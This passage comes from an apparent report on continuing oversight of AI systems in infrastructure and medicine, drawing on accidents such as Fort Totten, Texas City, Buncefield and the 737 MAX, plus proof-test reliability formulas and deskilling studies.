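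An AI system can decline in a similar way if staff compare it only with its recent past. Suppose a hospital investigates whenever a model's accuracy falls by more than 10 percent between quarterly reviews. A model that loses 5 percent of its remaining accuracy every quarter will pass every review but will have lost 46 percent of its original accuracy after three years. Staff would find the problem by the third quarter if they compared each result with the one at launch.

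### A better test that did not become routine

The Washington metro authority already knew how to find the fault. In June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. The drivers of the trains behind them saw the danger and braked, stopping about 50 feet and 20 feet short. An engineer heard about it only because someone happened to mention it while discussing another fault.

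The authority's engineers discovered that a circuit could detect trains at its ends but miss them in the middle. Until then, technicians had tested a circuit by placing a shunt, an electrical connection that imitates a train, across the rails near one end. Within two weeks of the near-collisions, the engineers issued a bulletin requiring a second test in the middle. In October 2006 another bulletin required tests at both ends and in the middle after certain parts were replaced, including one that was replaced at Fort Totten.

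Four years after the first bulletin, investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor. None knew of the bulletin's requirement, although all had been technicians at the time of the near-collisions. The Fort Totten circuit consistently failed the middle test when investigators ran it. The NTSB concluded that if either crew had run that test in the days before the crash, they would have found the fault in time.

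The new test had never fully replaced the old one in everyday paperwork. Technicians still used a 1982 maintenance instruction that called for a single shunt. Their form had boxes for the two ends of the circuit but nowhere to record a test in the middle. A revised procedure was still in draft when the trains collided.

Requiring metro staff to sign that they had received and understood safety notices did not solve the problem. The NTSB had recommended this after a fatal collision in 1996, and the authority adopted such a rule. But it kept the signed sheets for only two years and did not check whether technicians had changed how they worked.

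The engineers had also written software to search past records for signs that a circuit had lost a train. They ran it weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly. Managers later said staff were still using it, but a superintendent found no records of the results.

The Fort Totten fault lasted only five days. A monthly scan on a random day would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling within that period, and a weekly scan about five in seven. The middle test was the better safeguard because crews would have done it as soon as they changed the circuit. But the scan could find long-standing faults elsewhere, such as the one at Rosslyn, where old records show that the circuit had been losing trains intermittently since at least 1988.

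When a hospital or utility finds a new way for an AI model to fail, it can add the case to the tests that the model must pass before every update. Software can run these tests automatically, so catching a repeat of the failure no longer depends on technicians remembering a bulletin. Someone still has to keep the tests up to date and stop colleagues from bypassing them.

### Money, ownership and authority

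A launch is usually easier to fund than the years of review that follow. It has a date, a budget and a visible result. Successful review mostly prevents losses that nobody will ever see, so it is an obvious place to save money.

There is more opinion than data on how often organisations stop checking AI in infrastructure. In Power Magazine's *Why AI Pilots Stall Without Operating Discipline*, Travis Jones, an executive at the consultancy Logic20/20, argues that utilities often fund AI as discretionary innovation, which leaves it vulnerable to budget cuts. He says AI often belongs to IT or innovation teams that do not answer to the managers responsible for reliability. Utilities may also measure progress by how many models they build instead of by fewer or shorter power cuts.

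Jones mainly explains why trials never become permanent, which is almost the opposite of set-and-forget adoption. But the same arrangements could do harm when a trial does become permanent. If the innovation team moves on to its next project and the control room never formally takes over the model, staff may keep using it when nobody is responsible for testing it.

In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Lee writes that boards and investors are pushing for AI, which leaves less time for testing. He adds that the teams managing risk do not understand those managing adoption well enough, or vice versa. He also says that many organisations already fail to monitor their operational technology, in some cases because boards or regulators have limited the funding. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. Amazon's weekly target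 for AI use is firmer evidence of pressure to adopt.

Operators that rely on the vendor can also miss a necessary test, even if they follow its manual in full. The manufacturer of the Fort Totten equipment supplied a maintenance plan with quarterly measurements of power and frequency, but according to the NTSB, a technician who followed it exactly would not have found the false signal. The manufacturer knew that its equipment could produce related unwanted signals but considered them harmless. Hospitals that relied on Epic's validation also missed a necessary test.

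A fault report is of little use unless someone has to act on it. The maintenance centre opened a work order for the bobbing circuit on the morning of 17 June, but nobody acted on it before the crash. Shift supervisors were responsible for reviewing open orders in their areas. Senior maintenance managers, however, reviewed a list based on incident tickets, and this order never reached them because it had no ticket. The authority's chief safety officer also lacked the resources and power to deal with such problems across the organisation.

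Alsayed (2026) argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that organisations often monitor AI systems through dashboards and reports but have no procedure for restricting or reassessing a system when the results are bad. He is making the case for his own framework, which he tests on facial recognition, so the paper does not establish how common the problem is in infrastructure. His remedy is still sensible and simple to apply. For example, a utility could decide before launch that if a forecast's average error exceeds 4 percent for a week, the control room will switch to a backup method and a named manager will decide when to switch back.

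### Whether people lose the skill to check

Staff who rarely do a job without automation may become worse at it, which is known as deskilling. They may then be less able to spot the system's errors or take over when it fails. Recent evidence comes from colonoscopies in which AI highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

Sánchez reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The difference is six fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about two to ten.

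The study was observational, comparing 795 examinations before the change with 648 after it. Different patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for several other factors. Three months is also too short to tell whether any loss of skill would last.

A larger study from Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

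| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had used it.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

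The Norwegian study does not rule out a lasting loss either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some deskilling.

Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at judging the AI itself. Control room staff may go months without running the plant by hand, while the Polish doctors were still doing some examinations unaided. That could make deskilling worse in infrastructure, but we can't estimate by how much from the colonoscopy studies. An operator can measure deskilling by regularly having staff do the job without the system and recording how well they do.

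### Testing these explanations

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important warnings much easier to pick out. Knight's 97 emails, for example, look like an obvious signal now. At about 3,000 a week, the Washington metro would have had more than 2,000 alarms for apparently empty sections in the five days before the crash, and controllers could not have known which of them would matter.

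It is fairer to judge staff by whether they could have recognised the danger from what they knew at the time. By that standard, the controllers at Fort Totten did little wrong. The authority's managers look worse, because their engineers had identified this type of failure in 2005 and told them how to test for it.

A more serious problem is that the cases are few and come from organisations that have had accidents. Many other organisations may have unread alarms, outdated forms and unclear ownership without ever having an accident. Finding unclear ownership at 90 percent of operators that suffered a failure would tell us little if 90 percent of all operators had it too. The hospital survey suggests that unclear ownership may be common.

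Normalisation of deviance is especially easy to find after an accident, because almost any organisation has tolerated some small fault beforehand. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to record which faults different operators were tolerating, then see whether the operators tolerating the most faults went on to have more failures. Attention is easier to study, because an operator could insert known errors into a system's output during ordinary shifts, in a safe setting, and count how many of those errors staff catch.

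There is also a less critical explanation for limited review, which is that staff have better things to do. For many low-risk tools this is probably true. Suppose that checking a system costs c, that hidden faults arise λ times a year, and that an unnoticed fault costs h for each year it lasts. If the operator checks every T years and each check finds any fault, a fault will last about T/2 years before someone discovers it. The yearly cost is then roughly

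c/T + λhT/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2c / λh)

If checking a tool that schedules meeting rooms takes 20 hours of staff time, a fault arises once every five years, and an unnoticed fault wastes 100 hours a year, the best interval between checks is about 17 months. If a fault in a sepsis model did 100 times as much harm, with everything else the same, the best interval would be about seven weeks. An operator that checked both every month would spend too much time checking the scheduling tool.

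Less human checking can be safe even in a high-risk task if someone has tested the arrangement first. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so it did not miss more cancers.

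That trial supports reducing checks on individual cases, but only because researchers measured the effects of doing so. The calculation for the meeting-room tool also requires an estimate of how often it fails and how serious a failure would be. FirstEnergy's lack of an alarm test is hard to defend on these grounds, because its alarms had failed before and controllers depended on them to run the grid.

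An operator that has deliberately chosen limited review should be able to produce a dated record of that decision, the reasons for it and the changes that would make it reconsider. The record should list those changes because people find new uses for existing tools. If a hospital starts using its room-scheduling software to decide which operations to postpone, checking it every 17 months is no longer enough.

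## Scheduled tests and reviews in nuclear and process plants

Technicians at Fort Totten could have found the faulty track circuit with a test their engineers had already devised, but the test never became routine. Nuclear plants and process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, try to avoid this by scheduling tests and reviews that staff must do whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Most of the evidence from these industries concerns sensors, valves and older automation, and the industries have much less experience with AI.

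### Safety devices that sit idle

If the level gauge on a petrol storage tank sticks while the tank is being filled, a separate switch near the top should detect the rising liquid and close the inlet valve. Engineers call this a safety instrumented function, meaning a sensor, a controller and a valve or breaker that together bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. IEC 61511, the international standard for these functions in the process industries, requires operators to decide how reliable each one must be, show that it meets the target and keep testing it.

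A switch that closes a valve when a tank is full may not need to act for years. Some faults are obvious because they close the valve when the tank is half empty, but others leave the switch looking normal when it can no longer act. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the chance that a hidden fault has occurred keeps rising until someone finds and repairs it. Operators therefore schedule proof tests, which reveal hidden faults in safety devices that are normally idle. Technicians might simulate a full tank and check that the valve closes.

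Engineers can calculate how much this helps. Let λ be the number of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance that a switch has failed t hours after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. That chance is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one. An emergency could come at any moment in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is

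PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the switch fails about once in 57 years of service. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails in an emergency is about 0.009, or roughly 1 in 114. Over ten years without a test, the average is about 0.09, or 1 in 11. The approximation is slightly too high for such a long interval, and the exact figure is 0.083.

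Engineers group these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) gives the probability range for each level for functions that rarely have to act. Under IEC 61511, that means no more than once a year, according to Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems*.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
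|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Without yearly tests, the switch drops from level 2 to level 1, even though nobody has altered it and it looks the same from the control room.

### Imperfect tests and wrong assumptions

That calculation treats every test as perfect. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a white paper from an equipment vendor, adds a term for the faults that a test misses. If C is the share of dangerous faults that the test can find and L is the time the function stays in service,

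PFDavg = ½CλT + ½(1 − C)λL

Suppose yearly tests find 90 percent of the dangerous faults, and the operator keeps the switch for ten years. The first term is 0.008 and the second is 0.009, so the total is 0.017, which puts the switch back at level 1. The 10 percent of faults that the tests cannot find add more to the total than the other 90 percent, because they can last for the whole ten years.

Test results also help operators check the failure rate they assumed. The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF has a guideline, mainly for the oil and gas industry, on using failures recorded in operation to recalculate failure rates and adjust test intervals. Suppose a refinery has 50 of these switches. At the assumed rate, yearly tests should find about 0.9 hidden faults a year across the site. If they find four, the assumption was probably too optimistic, since the assumed rate would produce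 that many only about once in 80 years. If the true rate is four a year, the refinery would have to test slightly more often than every three months to stay at level 2.

The consultancy Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* points out that a full test often interrupts production. Operators therefore have to choose between losing money on frequent tests and not knowing whether the safety function still works.

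### Reviews at fixed dates and after changes

US law makes regular tests and reviews compulsory at sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. A company must:

- test safety equipment as often as good engineering practice and its own experience require, and record the date, the result and the name of the person who did each test;
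- correct equipment that is outside acceptable limits before using it again, or promptly if it can keep the process safe in the meantime;
- have a team update and revalidate its hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and what would prevent it, at least every five years;
- audit its own compliance at least every three years.

The rule also requires management of change, a formal procedure for assessing changes to a plant before making them. If a refinery replaces a valve with one that meets the same design specification, the change counts as a "replacement in kind" and is exempt. Otherwise the company has to work out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, the new operating procedures, how long it will take and who must authorise it, and then train the affected staff before restarting.

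An Environmental Protection Agency rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Hazard review*, requires a review at least every five years and another whenever a major change occurs. The scheduled reviews can catch slow wear and altered habits that nobody reported as a change. Without the additional reviews, a company could run a redesigned process for most of the five years before anyone assessed it.

### Texas City: tests signed off but not done

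On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. The process-safety rule had by then been in force for almost 13 years.

Staff restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a 170-foot tower. The liquid, normally 6½ feet deep, reached 158 feet. Controllers did not know this because the level transmitter showed 7.9 feet and falling. Its calibration came from data sheets that BP had probably not updated since 1975, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. A separate high-level alarm was broken and never sounded.

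The start-up procedure required a check of all the alarms. The CSB found that technicians began testing the critical ones the day before, but a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up and there was no time. The supervisor then initialled the procedure to confirm that the checks were complete. BP also had a formal safety review for restarts like this one, but the coordinator responsible did not realise it applied, so nobody carried it out.

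BP put ten trailers near the unit for people working on other projects, and the way it sited them shows that management of change had become paperwork. A team began the required assessment for one trailer, but nobody on the team had learned how to analyse the explosion risk, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. BP did no assessment for the other nine.

The reviews of the hazard analysis took place on schedule, in 1998 and 2003, but the reviewers missed the main danger, which was that overfilling the tower could release liquid through the unit's vent system. As a result, nobody gave the tower's level instruments priority for maintenance.

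The high-level alarm on the drum below the vent was also poorly tested. Technicians often pushed up its float with a rod, which set off the alarm but did not reveal damage that probably stopped the float from rising by itself. In terms of Yokogawa's formula, the test had low coverage, and repeating it more often would not have helped.

The CSB blamed a "check the box" habit, budget cuts and pressure to keep producing. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that it also faulted OSHA for not enforcing the rule at refineries. A legal duty to test is therefore weak protection if the people who need the plant running can also sign off on the tests. An operator could require the technician who does a test to sign for it, and someone outside production to approve any postponement.

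### Buncefield: a test that could disable the switch

Periodic tests did take place at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, but a tank still overflowed early on 11 December 2005. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account by Britain's major-hazard regulators, explains why both safeguards against overfilling failed.

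The tank's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called the maintenance contractor, but nobody established the cause. The defect log omitted many of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

The second safeguard was an independent switch like the one in the earlier example. Technicians tested it by moving a lever to simulate a full tank. They then had to return the lever to its working position and secure it with a padlock, but the manufacturer had not explained this clearly. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. After the tests they left the lever either in a position that disabled the switch or free to fall into one. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel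 storage sites* later warned other sites of the same danger.

The contractor had replaced the switch in 2004 without a formal management-of-change process, which would typically have included checking whether the test procedure also had to change. Independent auditors who examined the site's management systems recommended that year that the people coordinating contractors should be competent to do so, but the site seems to have done little in response.

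A proof test should therefore end with a check that the device is back in service. At MISO in 2003, an analyst repaired the state estimator but forgot to restart its automatic runs. Staff who disconnect an AI system from live data to test it could easily forget to reconnect it, so they need to confirm afterwards that live data are going in and alerts are coming out.

These two accidents are good evidence of how scheduled checks fail, but not of how many accidents such checks prevent. The case for proof tests rests more on the reasoning behind λT/2, which is that a hidden fault in an idle device lasts until a test or an emergency reveals it.

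### How nuclear plants review themselves

Nuclear operators in many countries also carry out a much broader periodic safety review. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes a review of all important aspects of safety, typically every ten years. The review can help regulators decide whether a plant may run for longer than planned. The agency has also circulated a draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, to member states for comment.

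Reviewers compare the plant with modern standards as well as with its condition at the last review. This helps them notice gradual decline that can pass a series of quarterly checks. Ten years is far too long to wait before checking a machine-learning model, but an operator could similarly test an old model against both the best current alternative and its past results.

The United States has relied on continuous oversight instead of a formal review every ten years. Under the maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, companies monitor whether equipment important to safety is performing well enough. For example, a plant might decide that its emergency generators should fail to start no more than twice in two years. A third failure would require corrective action, even if another generator had started each time and nobody had been in danger. Companies must also evaluate the whole programme at least once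 every refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between evaluations.

Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes a plant can make without asking the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. Plant staff screen a proposed change to see whether it could affect the equipment, procedures or calculations in the plant's safety report. If it could, they answer eight questions. One is whether the change would increase the likelihood of important equipment malfunctioning by more than a minimal amount, and another is whether it could cause a malfunction with a different result from any already assessed. If any answer is yes, the company needs the NRC's approval. Otherwise, it can go ahead but has to keep a written evaluation.

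Operators of AI systems could use a similar screen to avoid giving every update a full review. They might ask whether an update gives the system new powers, uses new data, or makes it fail on cases it used to get right. Staff can't answer the last question from a vendor's release notes, so they would need to run a test.

### Nuclear regulators on AI

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications*. The paper contains principles for developers, plant operators and regulators, but is explicitly not a set of requirements or guidance. It covers managing an AI system according to its autonomy and the consequences of a failure, as Nuclear Engineering International reports in *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. According to NucNet, the regulators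 also want operators to validate and govern data throughout a system's life, and they recommend adapting existing nuclear standards to AI for now.

Adapting the existing standards is sensible, but it will be difficult for systems that keep learning. ONR's *New paper shares international principles for regulating AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) lists among AI's possible benefits that it could be "dynamically retrained" on new information and so improve rapidly. But rules such as 10 CFR 50.59 are written for changes that someone proposes and others assess before they take effect, and a model that retrains itself every night changes every night. An operator could instead retrain a copy and let it replace the working model only after it passes a review. That would slow the improvement, but the delay seems reasonable in a nuclear plant.

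### The search tool at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) uses AI at Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, for the much less sensitive job of searching the plant's documents. In November 2024 the vendor Atomic Canyon announced that it was installing the search tool, Neutron Enterprise, in what was reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that PG&E was introducing it in stages.

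Atomic Canyon trained its algorithms on 53 million pages of public NRC documents, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. The algorithms convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool can then search for passages with numbers close to a question's, so it can find a report on a "coolant leak" even if the engineer typed "water loss".

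Such a tool could return an out-of-date procedure or omit a relevant report, though it cannot move a control rod. An engineer will probably notice a wrong document more easily than a missing one. PG&E could check for both errors with a form of proof test. Staff would write 200 questions whose correct documents they already know, run them every month and after every update, and review each failure.

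Executives told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in building and running nuclear plants. Under management of change, a new use like that should trigger a new review even if the software stays the same. Some lawmakers and AI experts have called for more guardrails, according to The Markup.

Atomic Canyon has since launched a second assistant for the whole US nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes it as searching the industry's collective knowledge, while Neutron works with one station's procedures and maintenance records. A weakness in the fleet-wide assistant could affect many plants at once.

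### Why λT/2 does not work for a model's errors

The formula depends on faults being random and independent. Switches corrode at different times, so an engineer can estimate a failure rate. A model's errors, however, are systematic. If an inspection model cannot recognise cracks in composite poles, it will keep missing them until someone changes the model or its inputs, and there is no hourly failure rate to put into the formula. Repeating a test that uses photographs of wooden poles would never reveal the problem.

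Engineers already know that a failure rate is not enough to show that a function meets its integrity level. The equipment maker ABB stresses that the assessment must also consider "systematic capability", roughly how well the design process guards against built-in mistakes. Giving an AI model an integrity level based on λT/2 alone would be misleading.

Sharing a model also removes much of the benefit of a backup. Suppose a tank has two switches, either of which can close the valve, and β is the share of faults that would disable both at once. With perfect tests, the formula in Yokogawa's paper becomes

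PFDavg = ⅓(1 − β)²λ²T² + ½βλT

With the same failure rate and yearly tests as before, two fully independent switches have an average failure probability of about 0.0001. If 10 percent of faults are common to both, the probability is about 0.001, nearly ten times as high. If all faults are common, it is 0.009, the same as for one switch. Two copies of the same AI model with the same inputs share nearly all of the model's own errors, so a different method, such as a simple fixed limit, would be a better backup.

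A corroded switch endangers one depot, but a fault in an AI model can affect every site that uses the same version. Hundreds of hospitals, for example, used the original sepsis model with identical weights. A fault found at one site also warns all the others, provided that the operator reports it.

### Adapting the schedule to AI

Testing AI systems at fixed intervals still helps, because it limits how long a fault can last, provided the test can detect it. An operator can set the interval by weighing the cost of a check against the harm a hidden fault could do, as in the comparison of the sepsis model with the meeting-room tool.

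It is best to test a vendor's update before it goes live, but frequent releases can make this hard to keep up. If a vendor releases a new version every two weeks and a proper review takes three people two days, the operator needs 156 person-days a year to review one system. Staff might start initialling forms for checks they haven't done, as the supervisor did at Texas City. An operator could ask for a contract that lets it stay on a tested version and take two or three updates a year, apart from urgent security fixes. It could also run automatic tests on every update and keep the full review for those that fail or add new functions.

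The exemption for replacements in kind should not apply to AI models. A new valve that meets the old specification will behave much like the old one, but two versions of a model can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. If both catch 180 of 200 recorded transformer faults, the new version may still miss ten dangerous ones that the old version caught, so staff have to compare the versions case by case.

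These tests and reviews require people who understand both the plant and the model, and smaller operators may not have any. They could share test cases and reviewers, as long as each still tests on its own data. But each operator needs a named owner for every system it uses. At Buncefield, the manufacturer, the contractor and the site each relied on someone else to understand the padlock.

The owner also needs the authority to withdraw the system. US process-safety rules normally require a company to stop using defective safety equipment unless it has another way to stay safe, and the same principle would work for AI. Withdrawing the system is only realistic if staff still practise doing the job without it.

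## Monitoring in service: aviation and medical devices

Staff can only test for faults that someone has thought of. In aviation and medicine, regulators also collect evidence of unexpected faults from products already in use, and they can require every owner of a product to act on a problem that one owner had. The aviation cases below involve older automation, while the medical-device studies concern AI, mostly in radiology.

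### Flight data and confidential reports

Airliners record hundreds of measurements throughout every flight. In flight-data monitoring, an airline regularly downloads these recordings and runs software that picks out deviations from normal flying, such as fast approaches and hard landings. European rules require this for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes, while US airlines do it voluntarily.

The software also analyses uneventful flights, so the airline can calculate rates. Suppose 60 of the airline's 2,000 approaches to one airport (3 percent) were too fast, compared with 1 percent elsewhere. The airline could then look into that airport's procedures before an aircraft runs off the end of a runway. A utility that examines only incidents could not make this comparison.

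Recordings rarely show why a crew made a mistake, so aviation also relies on people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

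The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

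Control-room staff who follow an AI system's bad advice have the same reason to keep quiet. Unless staff have some protection, an operator may hear only about the errors they could not hide.

### From one A320 flight to a mandatory fix

An aircraft manufacturer remains responsible for its design after selling the aircraft. It has to collect fault reports, tell the regulator about dangerous faults and develop a remedy. Airlines must report faults too, and keep each aircraft in line with the approved design. If the regulator finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design may share, it can issue an airworthiness directive. Airlines may not fly an affected aircraft unless they comply with the directive.

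A recent fault in the Airbus A320 family went through this process quickly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising near Tampa, Florida, pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary note from France's accident investigators, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. People were hurt, according to the headline of AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

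Airbus found a weakness in one type of elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. When the computer ran software version L104, intense solar radiation could corrupt its data. In the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), a software update had introduced the problem.

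Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA made the fix compulsory on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. Airlines had to complete the fix before each aircraft's first flight on 30 November, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). The FAA's equivalent, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), also banned airlines from installing the affected computers on certain aircraft. EASA has since issued a revised directive with alternative ways to comply.

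EASA issued its order when Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified the computer only as a "possible contributing factor", according to EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026). Waiting for proof could have led to deaths, a far greater harm than the some disruption and unnecessary work a mistaken order would have caused airlines.

The remedy was to replace L104 with an earlier version, L103+. Knight Capital also went back to older software, but this made its losses worse because the old code contained a forgotten fault. Airbus knew which earlier version was acceptable, and airlines could find out which version each aircraft had. An operator of AI needs to know the same two things, and it may be unable to go back if the vendor hosts the model and has withdrawn the old version.

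The size of the fleet helped too. Suppose a fault occurs once in 6,000 aircraft-years. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft will produce about one case a year, but an airline with ten aircraft would wait 600 years on average to see one. That airline can learn of the fault much sooner only if other airlines report it.

### The 737 MAX between its two accidents

Boeing's 737 MAX had a conventional control function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

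On 28 October 2018, this happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that MCAS used, and continued to Jakarta. Their report to maintenance staff left out the stall warning and their use of the cut-off switches. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with repeated nose-down commands. The directive did not change the software or mention MCAS by name. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a lasting fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

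On 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The pilots had used the cut-off switches but could not recover. China and then the European Union grounded the aircraft within two days, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA allowed flights to resume in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

The FAA received the signal, understood that it was serious and used its legal power. Its mistake was to rely on pilots to catch the software's errors until a better fix was ready. The December estimate may have made this seem reasonable, because 15 accidents over decades implies a fairly small risk in any one month, especially while few of the aircraft were in service. But the estimate assumed that nearly all crews would respond correctly while several alarms were going off.

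Boeing had also been slow to act on a related fault. In 2017 it discovered that the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to fix this in 2020, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

An operator that finds a dangerous error in an AI system will often have to choose between withdrawing the system and telling staff to watch for the error. Relying on staff keeps the service running, but it is safe only if they can recognise the error and correct it in time. The operator can test this in a simulator first.

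### Practising without the automation

Pilots can take over from automation only if they can still fly well by hand. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots practise manual flying when their workload was low. The agency had found an increase in handling errors, and warned that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skills. EASA gave similar advice that year. Airlines can also use simulators to let pilots practise failures too dangerous to create in flight.

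This advice was not binding, and its effect is hard to measure. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

For a grid operator, the equivalent would be having staff make some forecasts or sort some alarms without AI during quiet shifts. Unless the operator logs how often each person does this, it will have the same gap in its knowledge as the FAA.

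### EASA's limits on machine learning

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

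The agency intends to start by limiting how critical an AI system's task can be. It would also prevent "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems", according to a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A model on an aircraft in service could therefore not retrain itself.

Monitoring is easier when every aircraft has the same fixed model, because a directive can name the version to remove. If each model kept learning from its own flights, the fleet would soon contain thousands of different versions.

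A fixed model can still become less accurate as airports, traffic and sensors change. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA therefore expects companies to record operational data, use them to check that the design assumptions still hold, and decide in advance which results would be unacceptable. This is close to continuing review, but it is only guidance, and there is little experience yet of how well it works in service.

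### How regulators learn of faulty medical devices

US manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the danger requires urgent action (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A company may recall a faulty device, which can mean correcting its software or removing the device from hospitals.

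European law puts more emphasis on looking for problems before anyone complains. Under the EU's 2017 regulation, manufacturers must collect and analyse evidence on a product's safety after it goes on sale, a process called post-market surveillance. They need a written plan for each device, with indicators and thresholds for reassessing its benefits and risks. For higher-risk devices, they must update a safety report at least once a year.

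They must also report a statistically significant rise in certain minor incidents. This could help detect drift, because a model that gets slightly worse may produce many small errors before it seriously harms anyone. But somebody has to recognise and record those errors for a trend to appear.

### What the adverse-event reports leave out

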